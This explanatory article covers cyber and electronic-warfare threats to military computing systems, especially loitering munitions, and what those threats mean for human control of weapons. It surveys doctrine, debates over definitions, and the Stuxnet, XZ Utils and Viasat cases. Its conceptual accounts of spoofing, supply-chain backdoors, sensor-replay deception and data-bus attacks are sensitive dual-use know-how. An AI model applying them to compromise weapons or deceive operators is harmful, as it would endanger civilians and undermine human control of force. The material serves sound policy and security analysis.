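# Cyber threats to military computing systems and human control over them

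## What does it mean to control a weapon that runs on computers?

Armed forces use computers to find targets, steer weapons, pass orders and track their own troops. A military computing system is any computer they depend on for these tasks, from the processor inside a missile to the network linking headquarters to units in the field. An enemy can therefore weaken an army by breaking into its computers, blocking their radio signals or feeding them false information.

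In another long-running debate, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers argue about how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The two subjects overlap because people control modern weapons through computers, which an enemy can attack.

### A battery of loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a small, expendable aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. On a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Bode and Watts (2023) discuss these munitions, which forces have used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine.

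Imagine a battery, simpler than a real one, with a dozen such munitions, a small crew and a command post some kilometres to the rear. Staff at the command post keep a shared map of enemy, friendly and civilian positions, and they give the crew an area to search. The crew launches a munition, which carries a satellite-navigation receiver to find its position and a downward-facing camera. The onboard computer steers the munition and compares the camera's images with a target profile, a stored description of, say, a missile launcher. When it finds a match, it sends the image over a radio link to the operator's screen, with a box round the vehicle and the vehicle's position on the map. The operator looks at the image, checks the position against the command post's map, and approves or refuses the strike. An approval goes back over the same link, and the computer steers the munition into the vehicle.

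The operator sees the launcher only in a camera image, labelled by a computer and sent by radio, next to a map that other people compiled from other sensors. If any of these is wrong, the operator has few ways to find out.

Real crews divide this work among more people. *Defining Autonomy*, a report by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The shared map has grown too. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, allied intelligence and civilian reports sent through chatbots. Each source improves the map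 but also gives an enemy another way to corrupt it.

### What an attacker can take away

Computer security specialists try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read its information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or software without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

A battery that loses confidentiality keeps working. An enemy who can watch its video feed learns which valley the crew is searching and moves the launchers elsewhere, or works out where the crew is and shells them. The operator doesn't notice the breach and still decides what the munition strikes.

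Loss of availability is usually visible to the crew because the picture freezes or the map stops updating. The munition may then circle, fly home, destroy itself or carry on, depending on how its designers programmed it for that case. If the operator has approved a strike on a launcher and a bus then pulls up beside it while the link is down, an order to break off cannot reach the munition.

Loss of integrity damages human control the most because the system may still seem to work. An intruder might shift the markers for friendly troops on the command post's map by two kilometres, or swap the target profile in the onboard computer. The operator could then follow the procedure exactly and approve an attack they would have refused if the map had been accurate, so the strike would be under human control only formally. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a U.S. Department of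 Defense policy directive, calls this result an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

An enemy can cause these losses through cyber operations, jamming or spoofing. A cyber operation works through computers or networks to spy on, disrupt, alter or damage other computers or what they run. It can attack any of the three properties, and the intruder who moved the markers carried one out. Jamming and spoofing belong to electronic warfare, the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to detect, block or deceive an opponent's equipment. A jammer drowns out the radio link until the munition's receiver can no longer pick out the operator's commands, so the battery loses availability. A spoofer sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. If the signal imitates navigation satellites, the munition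 may compute that it is over the search area when it is over a village, which is a failure of integrity even though nobody has altered the software.

Jamming and spoofing need not target a particular victim. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that such attacks target a capacity, such as navigation or communication, and that many of them cover a whole area. The battery may lose its link to a jammer whose crew does not know the battery exists. The categories also overlap, since an enemy who transmits a false command into the munition's computer is using spoofing to achieve the effect of a cyber operation. The U.S. Department of Defense nevertheless lists cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys separately among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human error. A decoy needs no electronics. A plywood launcher can match the target profile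 while every computer in the battery works as designed.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much a cyberattack threatens human control of a weapon depends partly on which tasks are left to people. With a human "in the loop", the weapon needs a person's approval for each strike. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless a supervisor stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated.

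The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the American categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, with a human on the loop, still counts as autonomous under the directive because it can select and engage targets without further input, even though someone may override it. The imaginary battery is semi-autonomous so far, which is typical. In most existing loitering munitions, a human authorises strikes on targets that the system designates, according to *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*, Royal Holloway's summary of a 2023 study by Bode and Watts.

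Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. Under the US directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to home in on it. Choosing a general class, such as a model of tank, does not count as selecting the target. A crew that sends a munition after three launchers a scout has just reported is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If it sends the same munition to search the valley for any launcher of that model and strike without further approval, it is using an autonomous one.

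Autonomy can also vary within one weapon, so a single label for the whole weapon hides differences between its functions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but people choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets but has no autonomy in the other three functions.

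A remotely piloted aircraft has no one on board, but an operator elsewhere actively controls it and can make every decision about targets and force. Anews explained in November 2026 that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons work without artificial intelligence (AI).

Decision-support systems propose targets or actions for a person to approve or reject, and do not fire weapons themselves. In the battery, such a system might rank the vehicles that scouts have reported and recommend which to attack first. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes how attention to military AI began with autonomous weapons, while the use of AI in targeting decisions appears to be growing. But a person can approve a recommendation without really considering it. An American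 delegation, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, told other governments that an operator who only presses a button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

The practical difference between these arrangements shows when the radio link fails.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Flies the munition, finds the target and orders the strike | The munition crashes or drifts off course |
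| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | No new attack can begin, but a munition already diving at an approved target may continue |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | Attacks may continue with nobody able to stop them, unless the designers programmed the munition to break off |
| Human out of the loop | Sets the search area and target profile before launch | The attack goes ahead as before |

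### Why people dispute the definition

In 2026 three American organisations gave different impressions of whether autonomous weapons exist. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* lists systems that have had autonomous functions for decades: the Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot air-defence system, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class. Under defined conditions, all of them can select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. The Congressional Research Service wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. At CSIS, Bondar and Mande wrote that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but a few pages later they wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. The disagreement is more about what counts as "autonomous" than about the hardware.

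Lundgren and Wood divide definitions of autonomous weapons into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. On the standard view, which the U.S. Department of Defense and the ICRC share, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input. This definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines, although the U.S. directive excludes mines in a separate clause. Lundgren and Wood find the standard view too broad for most purposes.

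Some definitions of an autonomous weapon set stricter conditions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. The scholars Taddeo and Blanchard describe an artificial agent that changes its own internal states to reach a goal, and that may also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon able to rewrite its own rules could not pass the tests that the law requires, so the definition would decide the case for a ban in advance. This is a good objection to definitions that require such learning, but it is less fair to Taddeo and Blanchard, who treat rule-changing as optional. They require only a change of internal state, which occurs in the battery's computer whenever it switches from searching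 to diving.

A definition also determines which weapons a rule covers, so delegates at the United Nations talks in Geneva have argued over single words, such as "identify". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an account from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes two readings. Identifying a target could mean matching an object to a profile, as the battery's computer does, or drawing up the profile, which people do before launch. On the second reading, the definition would not cover the battery, however freely it attacked, and the ICRC warned that many other weapons would also be excluded. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' working draft, kept the word but closed this gap by specifying that a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

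Delegates also disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal". China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland were among those that saw no need for it, partly because the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by lethality. The text of September 2026 covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates shortly before they adopted the text that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, and that the group had not accepted wording based on its purpose. A battery bought only to destroy unstaffed radars would therefore count if it could kill someone. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group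 of Governmental Experts* (2026), by contrast, calls the draft definition workable and urges states not to narrow it.

Bondar and Mande argue that software alone can be a weapon. They say a program that selects targets and directs munitions without a human should count as an autonomous weapon, just as a munition does. If the command post's software chose the launchers and dispatched the aircraft, a definition that covered only the aircraft would miss the software that made the selection. They are right, but their proposal would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include much of what is now called decision support. American officials have had reason to consider the point since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

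### Control that travels over computers

A person can control a weapon without steering it by hand. The Congressional Research Service explains that in American policy, human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Others ask for more, and accounts of "meaningful human control" differ over what a person must know and be able to do. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance, which they try to secure through design and testing.

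An enemy can attack both direct and indirect control. Direct control of the battery needs a working radio link, an accurate screen and an onboard computer that responds to a command to stop. Indirect control needs the munition to carry the same software that engineers tested, and to operate in conditions they tested it for. Autonomy is attractive partly because a munition that needs no radio link should stay useful when an enemy degrades or cuts communications. But its crew then relies entirely on a target profile, a navigation signal and a program, any of which an enemy may have corrupted, and has no link through which to notice the fault or call off the attack.

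The safeguards on such a weapon also depend on computers. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain further input from the operator. It needs a working communications link to obtain that input, and software that can still detect that something is wrong to break off. An enemy who attacks these systems could therefore interfere with human control of the weapon.

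## What do militaries and scholars mean by information warfare and cyber threats?

Information warfare, in its usual broad sense, means attacking, exploiting or protecting information and the systems that carry it to gain an advantage over an opponent. People have never agreed on how much this covers. Stein (1995), in *Information Warfare*, wrote that the US government had no official public definition and that its armed services agreed on little. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that there was still no official definition, and the Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) describes the concept as poorly defined and debated. The definition an army uses determines which specialists it sends to look for an attack on something like the battery of loitering munitions, and what they look for.

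### Shared computers and weapons with outside links

Staff could protect the first military computers by locking them in a room. By 1967 the US Department of Defense was buying machines that many people used at once, often from distant terminals, and its Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on how to protect secrets stored on them. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force and edited its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), which explained that isolation no longer worked and described how people might get at the information. They could tap the lines or record the radiation that electronic circuits give off. A programmer might fail to close a "trap door", a hidden entrance left for making later changes. Someone with an illegal terminal on the line could intercept a user's sign-off, cancel it and carry on in that user's name. The task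 force also warned that operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every condition, and that an attacker might avoid notice by deliberately causing faults that looked like ordinary malfunctions.

Computer security specialists would still recognise this list. But the task force's job was to protect classified information, so it focused mainly on unauthorised access to files. Its access rules would not stop an authorised scout from reporting a plywood launcher as a real one.

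Thomas Rona of the Boeing Aerospace Company came closer to that problem in *Weapon Systems and Information War*, a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Rona (1976) argued that modern weapons were so accurate that a target was very probably lost once a crew could aim at it. Thicker armour was no longer an economical defence, and defenders would do better to deny attackers the information they needed to aim.

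Rona then distinguished the links within the weapon from its links to the outside. Within the weapon, signals pass between parts such as the guidance system and the warhead, and engineers can specify and assess those connections with some confidence. The external links connect the weapon to commanders, supporting sensors, navigation references and the target itself, and Rona argued that they had become a major weakness. In the battery, they would include the satellite signal, the radio link, the command post's map and the light that reaches the camera from the launcher.

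An enemy can interfere with such links by disrupting them or by manipulating what they carry. Rona added a more ambitious method called misimprinting, in which a sequence of misleading messages teaches an opponent to use the wrong rules for making decisions. For example, the enemy might spend a month leaving decoys under camouflage nets and real launchers in the open, so that the battery's crew learns to ignore anything under a net. When the enemy then swaps them, the crew applies what it has learned and ignores the real launchers, even though no computer has failed. Rona wrote that victims often notice disruption but have great difficulty detecting the subtler methods.

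### Libicki's seven forms

The vocabulary spread in the 1990s. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND used "cyberwar" for military operations organised around information, including attacks on the communications an army relies on to know where it is and what it is doing. They used "netwar" for struggles over what a society believes. Neither strictly requires a computer, and one of their main examples of cyberwar was the Mongol army. Most people now use "cyberwar" more narrowly, to mean hacking.

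In autumn 1994 the Pentagon sponsored a war game between Blue, which represented the United States, and Red, a middle-income country planning to attack its neighbour. Libicki (1995) recalled in *What Is Information Warfare?* that Blue imagined hackers searching for holes in Red's computers, while Red imagined manipulating people through the media. Neither team knew how the other's information systems were wired, so nobody could show whether most of the proposed operations would work.

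Libicki, who worked at the US National Defense University, concluded that people were using one name for seven activities.

| Form | What the attacker does | Libicki's view of it as warfare in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control warfare | Strikes the enemy's "head" (commanders and command centres) or "neck" (their links to the troops) | Real |
| Intelligence-based warfare | Builds sensor systems to find targets, and hides from the opponent's | Real |
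| Electronic warfare | Blocks or deceives radar and radio, and makes and breaks codes | Real |
| Psychological warfare | Works on the minds of commanders, troops or whole populations | Real against commanders and troops, arguable against national will and culture |
| Hacker warfare | Breaks into civilian computer networks | Possible in future |
| Economic information warfare | Blocks a country's information flows, or dominates its high-technology industries | A blockade is possible in future; whether dominance is war is arguable |
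| Cyberwarfare | A "grab bag" that includes blackmail with personal data, semantic attacks and simulated battles | Ranges from possible to unlikely |

Some of these labels are now misleading. Libicki classified the hacking of military computers as command-and-control warfare and used "hacker warfare" only for attacks on civilian targets. His most speculative category was "cyberwarfare."

It nevertheless contains the idea most relevant to human control, the semantic attack. In Libicki's account, ordinary hacking makes a system fail. Under a semantic attack, the system keeps running and its users believe it is working, but its answers no longer match reality. A nuclear plant might shut itself down because someone had made its sensors register a false earthquake. The shifted markers on the battery's map would also make a running system give wrong answers. Libicki expected digital signatures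 and human oversight to deal with the problem before it became serious. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, which would help against an intruder. It would not help against a plywood decoy, because the camera's picture of the decoy would still carry a valid signature.

Another of Libicki's judgements now looks mistaken. He called it an outrageous fallacy that American forces might broadcast viruses into enemy computers, and asked who would design a computer to accept executable code over the air. Three decades later, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point treated related attacks as ordinary planning problems. Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024) discuss examples in *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, including a small drone with vulnerable Wi-Fi, and describe radio attacks that exploit a system's messages and protocols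 instead of relying on sheer power.

Libicki's larger complaint, that information warfare is defined too loosely, still stands. He wrote that if all the accepted definitions are combined, almost everything counts as information warfare. He thought a loose definition lets enthusiasts pass off one part, such as hacking, as the whole. He also thought it encouraged the belief that the United States could dominate information as it dominated the air, although nobody had shown that the two were comparable.

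### Networks as an advantage and a dependence

While Libicki doubted that information warfare was a single thing, American planners were rebuilding their forces around information. *Network-Centric Warfare* (1998), by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, is the best-known statement of this programme. In an older force, each ship or tank acts largely on what it can see. A networked force connects sensors, commanders and weapons, so that one unit can fire at what another has found. Because its units all see the same picture of the battlefield, they can also coordinate without waiting for detailed orders.

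Cebrowski and Garstka borrowed from the computer industry the rule of thumb that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its membership. The reasoning is that *n* stations can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the battery's dozen munitions talk only to the command post, there are 12 links. If all 13 stations can talk to each other, there are 78. The munition that spots a launcher can then pass it to whichever other munition is nearest, and that saves minutes. (The rule exaggerates, since most pairs have little to tell each other.)

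Extra links protect availability, because a message can go round a jammed or broken connection. Libicki similarly argued that many attacks would gain attackers less as forces moved from one central system to distributed ones. But extra links also make a loss of integrity worse, because a false launcher entered at any one station appears on every screen. Commanders may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

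Militaries also come to depend on their networks. A crew that always has the shared map stops practising without it, and an army that can rely on satellites buys fewer alternatives. In the 1990s, an editorial writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age* called the United States the "world's fattest target" for information attack. The US Army is still trying to reduce this dependence. According to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), the Army's guidance of October 2026 describes its communications as "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links" and calls for hardened ground networks, including fibre-optic cable. It also calls for AI that processes data from many kinds of sensor and shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. Although cable would make the force harder to cut off, faster processing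 would leave people less time to notice false data.

### How the United States, Russia and China divide the subject

American doctrine treats cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and information as separate subjects, each with its own publication for all the services. In Olson and colleagues' summary, cyberspace consists of interconnected networks of information technology, down to embedded processors, so it includes a networked computer inside a munition. Electromagnetic attack uses electromagnetic or directed energy, or missiles that home in on radar, against people, facilities or equipment. "Operations in the information environment" combine several specialities to influence how people behave. The US Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication (SDP) 3-102, Operations in the Information Environment* (2025) lists cyberspace and spectrum operations among these specialities, along with deception,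 public affairs and others, so hacking is both a separate subject and a part of these broader operations. The Department of Defense (2023) defines the information environment in terms of how "humans and automated systems" derive meaning from information and act on it. That wording would cover deceiving a target-recognition program as well as deceiving an officer.

The separation between cyber and electromagnetic actions affects who may act and who pays. Olson and colleagues explain that American forces classify an action as one or the other partly because the risks differ. Power and line of sight usually confine a radio attack to one area. A cyber attack follows logical connections, which may lead far from the battlefield, so commanders face tighter restrictions on it. But many attacks are both. The West Point team judged a clear separation "infeasible" and proposed that staffs ask instead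 how an effect reaches its target, how far it spreads, and how much of it the attacker has determined in advance.

The current edition of the Defense Department's cyberspace doctrine dates from December 2022 and is unclassified, but only people with a department access card can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). The new term "expeditionary cyberspace operations" covers cyber operations that require troops to deploy physically, which brings hackers closer to the front and to jammers. In *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that officials had previewed a new strategy that emphasizes offensive operations and AI.

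Russian theorists use a wider concept, "information confrontation", which applies in peacetime as well as war. It has a technical side, aimed at computers, networks and signals, and a psychological side, aimed at the beliefs and decisions of soldiers, leaders and the public. The Russian Ministry of Defence's *Conceptual Views on the Activities of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation in the Information Space* (2011) includes both in its definition of information war, which covers damaging information systems, mass psychological influence on a population, and coercing a government into decisions that suit its opponent. Russian military writers also have a theory of "reflexive control", in which one side feeds its opponent selected information so that the opponent freely chooses what that side wants. The theory resembles Rona's misimprinting but is older and developed separately.

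Chinese doctrine describes war as developing in stages. In "informatised" war, networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and the side that controls information has the advantage. In "intelligentised" war, AI takes over more of the analysis and decision-making. The Chinese government's white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) presents war as moving towards the informatised form, with intelligent warfare on the horizon. Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND report *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018) draws on Chinese military writings to explain what this means for targeting. The People's Liberation Army sees war as a contest between whole systems of forces, and plans to paralyse the opponent's system without having to destroy every unit in it. Attackers therefore use missiles, jamming and hacking to target the information flows, command posts and sensors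 that hold the system together, and to disrupt the timing of its decisions.

China has reorganised its military more than once to suit these ideas. At the end of 2015 it put its space, cyber and electronic warfare troops into one Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and created separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks.

The three approaches overlap more than their different terms suggest. Libicki noted that American forces paralysed Iraq's command system in 1991, and Chinese strategists studied that war closely. The Atlantic Council now describes countering an adversary's whole chain of command, communications, sensing and targeting as a critical priority for American commanders, and Engstrom found a very similar idea in the Chinese texts. The clearest remaining difference is institutional. American staffs must classify an action as cyber, electromagnetic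 or psychological before they know who may approve it, whereas the Russian and Chinese concepts start with the effect on the opponent.

### What a definition leaves out

Suppose the operator's screen shows a launcher beside a farm, but no launcher is there. An intruder may have altered the command post's map. A spoofed satellite signal may have given the munition a false position, so that the map shows a real launcher in the wrong field. Enemy troops may have built a decoy, or someone may have sent a false sighting through a chatbot meant for civilians, like the one that feeds Ukraine's Delta.

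A specialist who understands the threat as intrusion will examine the computers. If an intruder altered the map, the specialist may find the change and learn what to repair. In the other cases, the specialist will find the software intact, and the crew may trust the picture more than before. Someone working from Rona's diagram would also check where each piece of information came from, and might catch the spoofed signal, the decoy or the false report.

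The wider view, however, gives engineers much less to act on, because no software patch can stop people from being fooled. It also has political uses, because a government that counts psychological influence as an attack can treat foreign journalism or domestic criticism as part of a war. Russian and Chinese officials have long argued for international rules on "information security" that cover content as well as computers.

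The American divisions also obscure attacks that depend on combining methods. An enemy might jam the battery's secure link until the crew switches to a weaker backup, then break into the backup. The electronic warfare staff would record jamming and the cyber staff would record an intrusion, but neither staff could tell from its own record how the enemy got in.

### Whether cyber operations matter in war

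Thomas Rid gave the best-known sceptical argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Rid held that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He argued that no recorded cyberattack met all three conditions, and that politically motivated attacks were new versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Rid thought these attacks could even reduce violence by letting states do such things without killing anyone. John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that war requires force but the force need not be lethal, and that destroying things can be an act of war.

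This dispute is partly about the definition of a word. Rid more usefully observes that code can hurt people only through a machine capable of harm. Most civilian computers control nothing very dangerous, but a loitering munition already carries an explosive, so an intruder who gains control of it has to do much less to hurt someone.

Other sceptics question how well cyber operations work. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) found that sabotaging Iranian uranium centrifuges took intelligence, testing and planning on a scale available mainly to powerful states, and that the effect was limited and temporary. Such operations depend on deception, so attackers have to avoid conspicuous damage, which would lead the victim to look for them.

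Lennart Maschmeyer turned this into a general theory in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). An attacker wants to act quickly, cause a large effect and keep control of it, but gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the others. Hackers cannot rely on force, so they need to find weaknesses in a system that someone else built and may change at any time. Haste makes failure or accidents more likely. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them. The NotPetya malware of 2017 had a very large effect, but it spread beyond Ukraine and damaged companies around the world, including Russian ones.

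Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov reached a compatible result by another method in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019). They compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine and found no sign that the cyberattacks had affected the fighting. Their data came mostly from publicly disclosed attacks, so it would not capture undisclosed espionage.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gave both sides of the debate new evidence. In *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (2022), David Cattler and Daniel Black argued that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success up to then. They said observers had overlooked a large, coordinated campaign that included the attack on the Viasat satellite network as the invasion began. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed a longer period in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022). He found that disruptive cyberattacks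 might have helped modestly in the opening days but had mattered little since, compared with missiles and artillery, and that intelligence gathering had probably been more valuable. Bateman's assessment fits the record better. However, the attacks' limited effect in Ukraine does not prove that such attacks are inherently weak, because Ukraine had years of practice in defending itself and extensive help from foreign governments and technology companies.

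*Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines* (Black, 2024) describes how Russian hackers have since shifted from civilian infrastructure towards the phones, tablets and messaging accounts of Ukrainian soldiers. These operations are less spectacular, but they could give gunners the locations of targets.

Whether information warfare has had much effect on the war in Ukraine also depends on what one counts as part of it. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they attributed much of the loss to Russian electronic warfare. An American analyst would leave those drones out of a study of cyber operations. In Russian terms, they belong to the technical side of information confrontation, which by that measure has had a great effect on the war.

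Maschmeyer's trade-off suggests which attacks on the battery are most likely. An officer who needs to bring down the munitions the same day will call for a jammer, because breaking into their software could take months and the next update might undo the work. Intrusion makes more sense against something that stays in service for years and that many units share, such as the map server or the software every munition carries. It would also make sense if the attacker wants the weapons to keep flying but hit the wrong targets. The sceptics' evidence has little bearing on that last case, since they measured territory, coercion and the course of campaigns. A single corrupted target profile might affect none of those and still lead to the deaths of people whom no operator had meant to attack.

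## How can an attack reach a weapon's computers, and what have tests found?

To swap the battery's target profile, an attacker must first reach the computer that stores it. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could enter or influence it. For one of the battery's munitions, these points include the radio, the navigation receiver, the camera, the port technicians use to load software, and the companies that supplied the parts.

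The munition has no internet connection, so a hacker on another continent cannot find it online and try passwords. USB devices and compact discs can still carry an attack into such a weapon, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. An attack can also enter through radio and radar receivers. A weapon may also exchange data with a system that is online, such as an electrical system, and an attack could come through that.

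Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East in 2008. The code spread through both classified and unclassified networks.

### Suppliers and maintenance equipment

An attacker can tamper with a component before the manufacturer builds it into a weapon. To do this, the attacker must gain a position inside a supplier, sell it counterfeit parts, or secretly add code to the software it uses. GAO noted that many American weapons contain commercial and open-source software. A supplier may therefore be a volunteer who doesn't know about the weapon.

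Such an attack may take years to prepare, as a case from civilian computing shows. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a data-compression tool in many versions of the Linux operating system, and became one of its maintainers before hiding a back door in it. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the code before most systems had installed it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A successful change of this kind could end up in every munition on a production line, but the attacker has little control over which products use the component and may be unable to adjust the code afterward.

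Maintenance equipment gives an attacker a more direct route to a chosen weapon. Technicians connect a laptop to the munition to load software and target profiles, so an attacker who infects the laptop may be able to alter both. The attacker has to know the weapon's software in detail, because the malicious code must work without further instructions. The munition can block the attack by rejecting any file that the manufacturer has not digitally signed, but this protection fails if the attacker steals the signing key or infects the computer that signs the files.

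The best-documented attack through engineers' computers, Stuxnet, hit an industrial plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and Nicolas Falliere and colleagues at Symantec analyzed its code in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). It spread on USB drives and local networks, searching for Windows computers that engineers used to program Siemens industrial controllers. When it found controllers set up like those at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, it changed their instructions.

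In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner distinguished two versions of the attack. The earlier one closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, while replaying a 21-second loop of normal sensor readings it had recorded. The later version drove the rotors too fast and then too slowly. It suspended the controller's normal program while doing this, so the last normal speeds stayed in memory and the control room's screens kept showing them.

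The code's purpose and method of concealment are well established, but the damage it did is a little less certain. International inspectors' records show that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security judged Stuxnet a plausible cause. The evidence about who was responsible comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, which neither government has officially admitted. Later reports said that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get it into the plant.

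Stuxnet matters to the debate on human control because the operators at Natanz were present, trained and free to stop the machines, but all their readings came through the corrupted controller. An infected maintenance laptop could mislead the battery's crew in the same way if it replaced the target profile and then displayed the old one whenever a technician checked.

### Connected networks

Weapons connect to networks to receive orders and maps. Those networks often also carry less protected systems for logistics, personnel and other business. An attacker who breaks into one of these systems can look for a path to the others, including the weapons. The attacker usually gets in with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw, then needs time to gain wider privileges. An attack through the network can reach many machines at once. Defenders can limit the damage by dividing the network into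 segments and monitoring the traffic between them.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a cyberattack disconnected modems from Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. According to the company's *KA-SAT Network Cyber Attack Overview* (2022), an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-login device and moved to the part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. The intruder then sent genuine management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, which left the modems unable to connect but did not harm the satellite.

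In May 2022 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. Its effect on the fighting is harder to establish. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. A side effect in Germany is better documented. The manufacturer Enercon lost remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running in automatic mode, much as a weapon with a human on the loop might keep operating if it lost contact with its operator.

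### Radio and satellite links

A radio receiver must process a signal before it can check whether the signal is genuine. If the processing software has a flaw, an attacker without a valid key may be able to exploit it by sending a specially crafted message. The attacker needs a transmitter within range and a good knowledge of the equipment, which may require a captured example. Encryption, narrow antenna beams and rapid switching between frequencies make the attack harder.

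Some links have lacked encryption. In 2009, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used inexpensive commercial software to watch video from American Predator drones. This compromised the video's confidentiality but did not give the militants control of the aircraft.

The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic trials of weapons, warned of more dangerous attacks in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, its account of assessments in fiscal year 2023. These included radio transmissions that carry malicious code and direct attacks on weapons' data buses, the shared wiring through which a vehicle's parts exchange messages. Many older designs accept any correctly formed message without checking who sent it, so one compromised part can issue commands to others. During that year's assessments, relatively simple radio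 attacks critically disrupted missions. DOT&E did not publish which missions were disrupted or what the crews saw.

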